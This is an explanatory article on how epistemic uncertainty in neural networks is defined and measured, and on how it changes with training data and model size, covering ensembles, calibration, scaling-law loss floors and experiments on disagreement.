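# How epistemic uncertainty in trained neural networks changes with data and model scale

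## What epistemic uncertainty is and how it is measured in a neural network

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. A person who picks up an unfamiliar coin does not know whether it is fair, but a thousand tosses would mostly settle the question. The result of the next toss would still be unpredictable, and this remaining uncertainty is called aleatoric. Machine-learning researchers use both terms to describe the predictions of neural networks, mainly because the distinction helps them decide whether to collect more training data, which may reduce epistemic uncertainty but will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

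More data and better models should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but how much remains in the largest networks, trained on the most data, depends on what is measured. Researchers have used the term for the error that a model could still eliminate, the disagreement among several networks trained in the same way, and the width of a Bayesian probability distribution over a network's weights. These quantities can change in different ways as networks grow.

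### Probabilities, loss and entropy

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number P of parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of D examples. In a classifier, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". The network computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A language model works the same way, with the possible next fragments of text as its classes.

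Training usually minimises the log loss, which for one example is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gave the correct label y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605, so the loss is large when the network is confident and wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) recall in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected log loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

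Suppose the true probabilities of the labels for some input are q, and the network predicts p. Two formulas then describe the situation, both summed over the classes k:

- entropy: H(q) = −Σ q(k) log q(k)
- divergence: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(k) log [q(k)/p(k)]

Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is to someone who knows q. It is zero for a certain outcome and 0.693 nats for a fair coin. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra expected loss from predicting p when the truth is q, and it is zero only when p = q. The expected log loss is the sum of the two, H(q) + KL(q‖p). If an input's label is "cat" nine times in ten and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.325 is entropy, which no predictor could avoid, and 0.368 is divergence, which a better predictor could reduce.

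*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) connects this split to the two kinds of uncertainty. The entropy H(q), averaged over inputs, is the irreducible loss and corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The average divergence is the reducible loss, which stems from the learner's imperfect knowledge and corresponds to epistemic uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only with respect to the given inputs. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list among its sources measurement error, physical randomness and inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the label. For example, a blurred X-ray leaves open a diagnosis that a sharp one would settle. Switching to sharp images changes the prediction problem and lowers its irreducible uncertainty.

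### Three quantities under one name

Reducible loss is the most direct measure of missing knowledge. It includes error from too few examples and error from a network too small or badly designed to represent the true probabilities. Computing it requires q, which is known only for artificial data sets, so researchers have to infer reducible loss from how the total loss falls as D and P increase.

Disagreement among networks is easier to measure because it doesn't require the correct label. Researchers train several networks, give them the same input and compare their outputs.

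Posterior width comes from Bayesian statistics. The prior is a probability distribution over the network's possible weights before any data, and conditioning it on the training examples gives the posterior. A wide posterior means that many different settings of the weights remain plausible. But different weights can give the same predictions. For example, exchanging two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) therefore warns against using the entropy of the weights to measure how much the uncertainty of the predictions would fall with more data. Defining the posterior over functions instead of weights removes this particular duplication.

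Such quantities often follow a power law as scale changes. A quantity follows a power law in the amount of data, D, if it is proportional to D^(−α), where α is the exponent. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. At α = 1, doubling the data halves the quantity. At α = 0.1, doubling the data reduces it by only about 7%, and halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. A loss is described by a power law plus a constant, the irreducible loss. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, note that classical theory gives posterior variance an exponent of 1 when the data can determine every parameter uniquely. That theory does not cover neural networks with more parameters than they need.

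### The entropy decomposition in three small cases

The standard way to compute disagreement starts from M networks, the members of an ensemble. For one input they output the distributions p₁ to p_M, whose average is p̄. Three numbers follow:

- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction, also called predictive entropy
- aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ), the average entropy of the members
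- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric = (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The last line is the disagreement. It is the average divergence of the members from their common mean, so it is never negative, and it is zero when all members output the same probabilities. It is also the mutual information between member and label. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its distribution, the mutual information is how much learning which member we picked would reduce our uncertainty about the label, on average.

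Two members and two classes are enough to see how this behaves. The probabilities in the first column are those for class A.

| Predictions of the two members | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row, each member is fairly confident, but they disagree. In the middle row, both members give the label a probability of 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.5 in both rows, so total uncertainty is the same, but the decomposition distinguishes the two cases.

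The bottom row shows almost no uncertainty of either kind, and it would look the same if both members were wrong. If the correct label is class B, the loss is 4.605 nats. If the two classes are in fact equally likely, the reducible loss is still about 1.6 nats. Disagreement is zero in both cases because its formula uses only the members' outputs, not the truth, so it cannot detect an error that all members share. Conversely, if the true probability in the top row is 0.5, the averaged prediction is perfect, yet the disagreement is 0.368.

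*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes this gap in general terms. In its decomposition, the epistemic and aleatoric terms can be computed from the model alone, without labels, but the term that relates them to the outside world is generally an "oracle quantity", which can't be computed without knowing the truth.

### Where the set of predictions comes from

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) popularised the most direct method. A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that share an architecture but start from different random weights and see the training examples in different random orders. The paper used M = 5 networks by default. Every network trains on the full data set. The older practice of giving each network its own random resample made results worse, perhaps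 because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Because the networks all train on the same data, their disagreement reflects random initialisation and ordering, and does not directly show how the predictions would have changed if the D examples had been different.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. If dropout is left on after training, running the same input through the network repeatedly gives slightly different predictions, which can be used like the predictions of an ensemble. The method's inventors gave it a Bayesian interpretation, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted it because a sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data, and the dropout rate is often chosen beforehand.

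Other methods approximate the posterior itself, which is too complicated to compute exactly for a neural network. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, with its width set by how sharply the loss curves there. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability, but it requires a lot of computation. With each method, one draws M sets of weights and applies the same three formulas.

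Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can depend heavily on the method. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. The Laplace approximation gave roughly five times as much total uncertainty as the deep ensemble, and its epistemic estimate accounted for nearly all of the increase. In the ensemble, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates both rose.

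### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Polygons are out-of-distribution inputs for a network trained only on rectangles, because they come from a different distribution than the training data. New rectangles generated the same way as the training set would be in-distribution. Inputs can be out-of-distribution to different degrees, from a slightly blurred version of a training photograph to a picture of something that belongs to no training class. Disagreement should be higher on out-of-distribution inputs, and a common test of an uncertainty measure is whether it can distinguish them from in-distribution ones.

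Calibration is a different test, and unlike disagreement it requires correct labels. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, Guo and colleagues explain, about 80 should be correct. To put a number on the failure, they sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compute

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

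where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. If 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, and the other 400 have confidence 0.70 and are right 70% of the time, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that calibration error grew with the depth and width of image classifiers even as accuracy improved. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined the same question for newer model families. A well-calibrated model can still have a lot left to learn. For example, if half the pictures in a dataset show cats and half show dogs, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture is perfectly calibrated, even though almost all of its loss is reducible.

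### Does the split isolate its two targets?

Since about 2022 the entropy decomposition has drawn steady criticism. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the labels. They argue that mutual information measures conflict, whereas epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance. Suppose a learner has no idea what the probability of class A is, so that every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The formulas classify 28% of its uncertainty as epistemic and 72% as aleatoric, although one would expect all of it to be epistemic. The epistemic term is largest for a learner who is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, even though that learner already knows something substantial, that chance plays no part.

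They also object to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any data arrive, good measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two measures share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the labels are noisy. The formula's aleatoric term is only the learner's current estimate of the noise, and a learner trained on little data will estimate it badly.

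Their small-scale experiments support this. They trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations, with M = 10, on between 1% and 100% of two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The noise in the images does not depend on D. Yet in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew, while the epistemic estimate was low from the start, even where accuracy was poor. This complicates the study of scale, because some of the uncertainty that more data removed had been counted as irreducible.

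Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the split on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For all twelve methods that yield a set or distribution of predictions, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 (1 would mean that both terms put the images in the same order). Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, though they calculated that limit for a related decomposition and not for the entropy formulas themselves. They also found that two separate estimators, one based on distance from the training data and one taken from an ordinary single network, had a correlation of only 0.15. The high correlations therefore seem to come more from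 the formulas than from the photographs. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, have since added the purely arithmetical reason that a small ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of the two terms.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that disagreement only estimates the quantity people want, which is the predictive entropy now minus the predictive entropy after unlimited further data. The estimate relies on the model to simulate the data it has not yet seen, and the simulation is poor when the model has seen few examples. The error was large even in toy models where exact Bayesian updating was possible and enough data were sure to reveal the true process.

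Yet disagreement works in practice, at least for some tasks. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label next, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that it beat predictive entropy, even in set-ups where predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They tentatively suggest that this is because disagreement tracks how much information the next label would give about the model's parameters, and active learning plans only a few labels ahead. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends the measure on similar grounds, arguing that it captures how much further data could reduce predictive uncertainty, provided that training updates on new data in an approximately Bayesian way. Rosso and colleagues accept the criticisms but keep the formulas as tractable diagnostics.

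Hofman and colleagues reply that no measure suits every task. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well three versions of epistemic uncertainty, each built from a different loss, distinguished images from outside that dataset. The score is the probability that a random outside image gets a higher value than a random CIFAR-10 image. When the outside images were photographs of house numbers, a deep ensemble scored 0.872 with the log-loss version, which is disagreement as defined above, 0.868 with a version built on squared error, and 0.776 with one that depends only on whether the members' top choices differ. That last version did best in active learning. The log-loss version's lead over squared error is slight, and the comparison covers only one family of measures. Mucsányi and colleagues compared a wider range of measures and found that the best detectors of corrupted images often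 did not use disagreement.

All of these successes involve ranking inputs, either by how unusual they are or by how useful they would be to label next. A measure can rank inputs well within one ensemble even if its values are far too low overall. Claims about scale compare the values themselves across networks with different sizes and training sets, so a good detection score does little to support them.

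### Sharp and imprecise credences

Some of the critics suspect that the more basic problem is using a probability distribution to represent ignorance at all. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. A sharp credence is a single exact probability, such as 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities, such as every value from 0.3 to 0.7, with none singled out as the right one.

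A single classifier outputs a sharp credence. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns such a learner an epistemic uncertainty of zero by construction, because the learner "pretends to have precise knowledge" of the probabilities. With an ensemble, one can average the predictions 0.9 and 0.1 and report 0.5, which is also sharp, or keep the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9 as an imprecise credence. Machine-learning researchers call such a set a credal set. A Bayesian posterior also gives a sharp credence, because it weights each possible probability and the weighted average is one number.

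Wimmer and colleagues see a reason to prefer sets, which can distinguish a learner that knows nothing from one that knows for certain that all outcomes are equally likely. A uniform distribution looks the same in both cases. They add that switching to sets does not necessarily make it easier to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

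## How much removable error is left as training grows

A single network gives one probability for each outcome, with no estimate of its own ignorance, but anyone with labelled data can score those probabilities. The average score includes the reducible loss, and researchers have tracked how the total falls across hundreds of training runs. Separating the reducible part from the rest is harder because it requires knowing where the loss would stop falling.

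### What the excess loss consists of

The expected log loss for one input is H(q) + KL(q‖p), where q again stands for the true probabilities of the labels and p for the network's prediction. Adding and subtracting the same sum shows why:

−Σ q(k) log p(k) = −Σ q(k) log q(k) + Σ q(k) log [q(k)/p(k)]

Averaged over all inputs, the first sum on the right is the conditional entropy of the label given the input, and the second is the reducible loss.

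It is natural to think of reducible loss as information that the input contains and the network has missed. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that the two are equal only if the network is calibrated. To see why, collect all the inputs that receive the same prediction p, and let c be the actual frequencies of the labels among them. The reducible loss then splits again:

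average KL(q‖p) = average KL(q‖c) + average KL(c‖p)

The first term on the right is the missed information, the average amount someone who had seen only the network's output would learn about the label by looking at the input. The second term is calibration error, which is zero when c = p.

A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a collection of clear photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, has a loss of 0.693 nats, all of it missed information. A second classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every picture, so its loss is 1.204 nats. Missed information again accounts for 0.693 nats of this, and the other 0.511 is calibration error. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.5 would remove the calibration error without using any information from the photographs.

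One can test for calibration error by fitting a correction that uses only a network's outputs and checking how much it lowers the loss on new data. For small language models that predict one character at a time, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such corrections removed less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss. A better correction might remove more, so the result is only a lower limit on calibration error. But if the result is representative, nearly all of a language model's reducible loss is missed information.

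### The scaling law and its constants

The total loss of a language model falls so regularly with scale that a short formula can describe it. Kaplan and colleagues proposed an early one in 2020, which Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, restate. In the letters used here it is

L = [(P₀/P)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b,

where P₀, D₀, a and b are fitted constants. The formula has no floor. As P and D grow without limit, L goes to zero, as if a large enough model could predict every word with certainty.

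Later that year, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant for each kind of data, such as images or video, and found that the loss above it followed a power law in compute. They interpreted the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy and the remainder as approximately the divergence between the data and the model, "under plausible assumptions" about the limits of infinite data and compute. For language, they plotted only the total loss.

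The version in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/P^α is the error that arises because a network with P parameters can't represent the true probabilities well enough, and it vanishes with unlimited parameters. B/D^β is the error from having seen only D tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and predicts, and it vanishes with unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and chose the five constants that best matched the final losses. E is therefore fitted, like the other four constants, and has never been observed.

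Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published scatter plot, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. The published constants fitted these points poorly, partly because of rounding. The original paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The fit was also poor because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which the team confirmed. The program also produced implausibly narrow error bars, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

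The table applies both sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This is the size of Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. The last column uses constants that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted to C4, a different collection of web text. Losses are in nats per token, and the last four rows are calculated from the constants and rounded.

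| | Original fit, unrounded | Refit | Fit to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.869 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.339 | 482.0 and 0.348 | 520.8 and 0.353 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.285 | 2085.4 and 0.366 | 1487.7 and 0.353 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| Total loss | 1.921 | 1.974 | 2.025 |

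The original fit and the refit differ by less than 3% on the total loss, but the original gives 45% more reducible loss. Most of the reducible loss in the original fit comes from too little data, while in the refit too little data and too small a model contribute about equally. The refit's estimate of the irreducible loss has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about a fifth of the reducible loss.

Under both fits, most of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible given its inputs, and the rest shrinks slowly with scale. Under the refit, a model with seven times the parameters and seven times the data, which takes about 49 times the computation to train, would have half of Chinchilla's reducible loss, or 0.078 nats. With the original constants, the larger model's reducible loss would be 0.126 nats.

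### How well the fits determine the floor

The dispute over Chinchilla's constants was mostly about how to divide a computing budget between parameters and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that the recommended split held up. But the best ratio of data to parameters depends only on the two terms that shrink with scale, not on the loss floor E, so this result is not evidence that the estimate of E is accurate.

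The data may not determine the floor at all closely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant law to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, the estimates of how much computation a model would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this was due to poor optimisation, since the usual procedure had missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. But better optimisation doesn't always solve the problem, since two fits to artificial data that were both within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75. Estimating the floor requires a much longer extrapolation than 300-fold, because the floor is the curve's value at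 infinite scale.

The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. In the additive law, the benefit of extra data is the same for a small network as for a large one. Videau and colleagues estimated from two large grids of training runs how the benefit really varies, and found that increasing P and D together lowers the loss by more than the additive law allows. Their alternative raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to a fitted power k:

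L = E + (A/P^α + B/D^β)^k

This formula is the additive law when k = 1. For models larger than any in the fit and trained on more data, it cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on one grid, though only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. A 5% error is tolerable when forecasting total loss, but at a loss of 2 nats it is 0.1 nats, a large part of the reducible loss. If k is not 1, the reducible loss can't be divided into a share due to size and a share due to data, which is how the table above divides it, because each share depends on the other.

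*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found a similar weakness. The additive law matched Hoffmann and colleagues' runs well when it was fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the low-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

Current estimates of the floor are no tighter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who use the spread of an ensemble to detect part of the reducible loss, used a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web text collected in August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. At about 4.7 bytes per token, as in one of their tests, that range is roughly 0.35 nats per token wide. Their text and models differ from Chinchilla's, but the range is wider than the whole reducible loss under any of the three fits.

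### What the floor depends on

Even a perfectly estimated floor would apply only to a particular set of inputs. A language model's input is the preceding text, so the floor depends on how much of that text the model receives. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) defines a separate floor for each context length n, the conditional entropy of the next token given the n tokens before it. More context can lower this entropy but never raise it. If a detective names the murderer in the last chapter of a novel, a model given only the last page has irreducible uncertainty about the name. If the model is given the whole book, some of that uncertainty becomes reducible. A longer context window can therefore turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without any change in the text or in what the network has learned.

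The usual definition also assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this makes the definition a poor guide to what real networks can learn. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits of output, the output's entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines all of it. A predictor with unlimited computing power could try every seed until one matched, so its loss would be close to zero after the first few hundred bits. But cryptographers believe there are generators for which no feasible algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. A network trained on the output of one of these would stay at a loss of 0.693 nats per bit however large it was, and fitting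 a scaling law to its losses would give 0.693 as the floor.

Finzi and colleagues therefore define two quantities relative to an observer with a limited computing budget. Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that the observer can't predict. Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure the observer can extract. More exactly, it is the information contained in the model that allows the shortest total description of the data within the computing limit. A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. Photographs of animals have a lot of epiplexity, because a network can learn shapes and textures from them. The same photographs with their pixels shuffled have almost none, although their time-bounded entropy is high.

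Epiplexity measures what a network has learned, so it can't replace reducible loss, which measures what is left to learn. Time-bounded entropy is more relevant to the loss floor, E. It suggests that E, when fitted to networks with limited computing power, estimates what is unpredictable for networks of that kind. E would then include any pattern in the text that takes more computing power to find than any of these networks has. Ordinary prose may contain few such patterns, but web text also includes things like passwords and cryptographic hashes. To the extent that E includes such patterns, the fitted reducible loss is lower than it would be if measured against a perfect predictor.

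### Measuring the divergence against a known truth

One way around not knowing the lowest achievable error is to create data whose true probabilities are known. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with normalizing flows, which are networks that convert images into random noise by reversible steps. Running a flow backwards turns noise into new images, and because every step is reversible, one can calculate the exact probability density the flow assigns to any image.

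Khorasani and colleagues trained a separate flow on each of the three classes in AFHQ, a collection of about 15,000 photographs of the faces of cats, dogs and wild animals. They then froze the flows and generated labelled images from them. For any image x, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of each class. Because the classes are equally common, the probability of "cat" is the density of x under the cat flow divided by the sum of its densities under all three flows. The researchers could therefore calculate both parts of a classifier's loss directly, without fitting a scaling law.

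For the animal faces, the floor was 0.012 nats, and a perfect classifier would be right 99.77% of the time. For a version of ImageNet with small images and 1,000 classes, the floor was 0.10 nats. These numbers are exact only for the artificial images, which are smoother than real photographs. Khorasani and colleagues also set the temperature of the class probabilities to 500 for the animal faces and 1 for ImageNet. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so this choice presumably affects the floor.

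The table shows how far two kinds of classifier remained from the true probabilities when trained on increasing numbers of these images. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and has to learn more about how the patches relate.

| Divergence (nats) after training on | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
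|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

ResNet-18's reducible loss fell by a factor of six. ViT-B started with a slightly lower reducible loss but hardly improved, even with 400 times the data. Khorasani and colleagues attribute ViT-B's result to the lack of pretraining, which transformers usually need when images are scarce. Whatever the cause, more data of the same kind won't necessarily remove a large reducible loss.

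The table is hard to reconcile with the scaling exponents in the same paper. If ResNet-18's divergence follows a power law, a fall from 0.160 to 0.026 over a 400-fold increase in data implies an exponent of about 0.30. But the paper reports fitted exponents of only 0.030 to 0.039 for four of its five architectures, and 0.135 for the fifth, MobileNetV3, a compact network. Halving the reducible loss takes about ten times as much data with an exponent of 0.30, and about 50 million times as much with 0.039. The 0.039 exponent is for ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the paper doesn't explain why such similar networks would differ so much. The range of dataset sizes used for the fits doesn't explain the difference either, because ResNet-18's exponent is still about 0.34 between 100 and 10,000 images.

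The paper's main claim is that reducible loss keeps shrinking after the total loss appears to level off, because irreducible loss dominates the total once there is enough data. Its figures for animal faces don't support that explanation. With 40,000 images, reducible loss is still twice the irreducible loss for ResNet-18 and nearly ten times for ViT-B. When reducible loss makes up most of the total, a large fall in it would also show up in the total. The claim is plausible where irreducible loss makes up most of the total, as with language models, but nobody knows the true distribution of language well enough to check it this way.

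Knowing the true probabilities helped in active learning. On the ImageNet version, Khorasani and colleagues let a classifier choose new training images either by predictive entropy or by the divergence of its predictions from the true probabilities. With the same number of labels, choosing by divergence raised accuracy 1.6 times as much, because predictive entropy wastes labels on inherently ambiguous images. The divergence is only available in an artificial world, where the true probabilities are known.

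They also used the flows to study the effect of training data that differ from the test data. They trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 animal faces after changing either the mix of classes or the quality of the images, and tested it on a balanced, clean set. With a mix of 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% wild animals, accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.4%. When they added strong random noise to the training images, accuracy fell to 76.9% and varied widely between runs.

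Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters more than its measured size, and say that the two shifts had comparable KL divergences from the original data. But according to an appendix, the reported divergence compares only class proportions. It is 0.293 nats for the uneven mix and about 0.0001 for the noisy images, whose classes were still balanced. The experiment shows that this network handled an uneven class mix far better than noisy images, but not that equally large shifts had different effects, because the noise shift was never measured on the same scale.

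## Measured disagreement as training data and network size vary

Researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the true probabilities or the correct labels, so they can study it on real photographs while varying D or P. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, list three expectations if disagreement tracks missing knowledge. It should fall as D grows, because test images become more likely to resemble a training image. It should rise with P, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. It should also be higher on out-of-distribution inputs than on in-distribution ones. The first expectation mostly holds, but the second fails more often than not.

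### Power laws in the amount of data

Rosso and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements. They trained image classifiers on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and of a similar 100-class dataset, and averaged each uncertainty over a fixed test set. For ResNets, the family of convolutional networks that includes ResNet-18, they used Monte Carlo dropout and repeated each run ten times with new subsets and initial weights. On logarithmic axes, disagreement fell roughly along a straight line as D grew. It was usually smaller than the aleatoric estimate, which also fell.

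Deep ensembles of five and ten networks and Markov chain Monte Carlo also gave power laws. But the Markov chains explored only a small part of the posterior, varying the weights in the first layer or first two layers and leaving the rest at the values found by ordinary training.

The slopes differed between set-ups. Rosso and colleagues write that the architecture, the inference method (how the set of predictions is produced) and the training settings all affect the coefficients "in unpredictable ways". For a vision transformer, even the schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) changed the trend. This makes it hard to treat the exponent as a property of the data or the architecture alone.

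In one case, disagreement rose with D. Rosso and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 when they combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights are changed slightly. They suggest that the method settles in broader regions of low loss as D increases, and that these regions contain a wider variety of functions, but they did not test this hypothesis separately.

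Disagreement can also stay flat as the amount of data grows. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, on increasing amounts of data from two question datasets and applied a Laplace approximation to the small set of extra weights that the fine-tuning adjusted. The uncertainties were the same for every amount of data. They think this is probably because the fine-tuning sets were tiny compared with the pretraining data. The approximation also treated the pretrained weights as fixed, so it excluded any uncertainty about them.

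The cleanest results come from a toy problem called two moons, where a network must separate two interlocking crescents of points. Rosso and colleagues tracked epistemic uncertainty in a small Bayesian network as the training set grew from 100 points to a million. In a separate test with 5 to 500 points, they used a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights. The posterior variance of the network's raw score approached the classical 1/D law, where D is the number of training points, regardless of the prior's strength.

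Their formulas for this case also show how confidence can hide uncertainty. Let π be the average predicted probability of one class and V the posterior variance of the raw score. When V is small,

disagreement ≈ ½ · π(1 − π) · V.

For the same V, disagreement is about 25 times lower at π = 0.99 than at π = 0.5. Networks tend to become more confident as they train on more data, so some of the measured fall in disagreement may come from this added confidence rather than from a narrower posterior.

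### Very small training sets

The smallest CIFAR-10 subset in those power-law fits had 12,500 images. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ten ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10, some much smaller, and measured their disagreement on the test images. Disagreement fell with more data above about a thousand training images, as expected, but rose with more data below that. A power law fitted to the larger subsets would therefore wrongly predict the most disagreement for the smallest ones.

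When the ensemble was trained on plenty of data, disagreement was clearly higher on the test images it misclassified than on those it classified correctly. With very little training data, disagreement was similar for both groups, so it did not help identify mistakes.

To vary both D and P, Fellaji and Pennerath switched to multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They used two hidden layers and varied the width of those layers. At each combination of width and training-set size, they measured disagreement among the ten networks of an ensemble and among 30 dropout samples from a single network.

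On MNIST (handwritten digits), disagreement fell as D grew, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was highest along a diagonal ridge running from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot of data. It was very low for large networks with little data, where theory predicts the most disagreement. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". The hole appeared with both methods, although dropout also produced an unexplained irregularity at around 500 images.

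Insufficient training may partly explain the hole. Fellaji and Pennerath trained every CIFAR-10 perceptron for 200 passes over its data, so if the batch size was constant, a network with 500 images took only a hundredth as many training steps as one with 50,000. Networks whose predictions were still nearly uniform would agree with one another. But larger networks were more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same data, so insufficient training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, ten networks trained on very little data can agree closely while they still have most of the task to learn.

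### Larger networks

The effect of P varies across methods even more than the effect of D does. The first three rows of the table are from Rosso and colleagues, and the last two are from Fellaji and Pennerath.

| Networks | Method | Disagreement as P grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets with 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | IVON | Rises |
| The same ResNets, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | Roughly flat |
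| Vision transformers | Dropout | Falls slowly |
| Perceptrons, MNIST | Deep ensemble or dropout | Falls |
| Perceptrons, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble or dropout | Rises, then falls |

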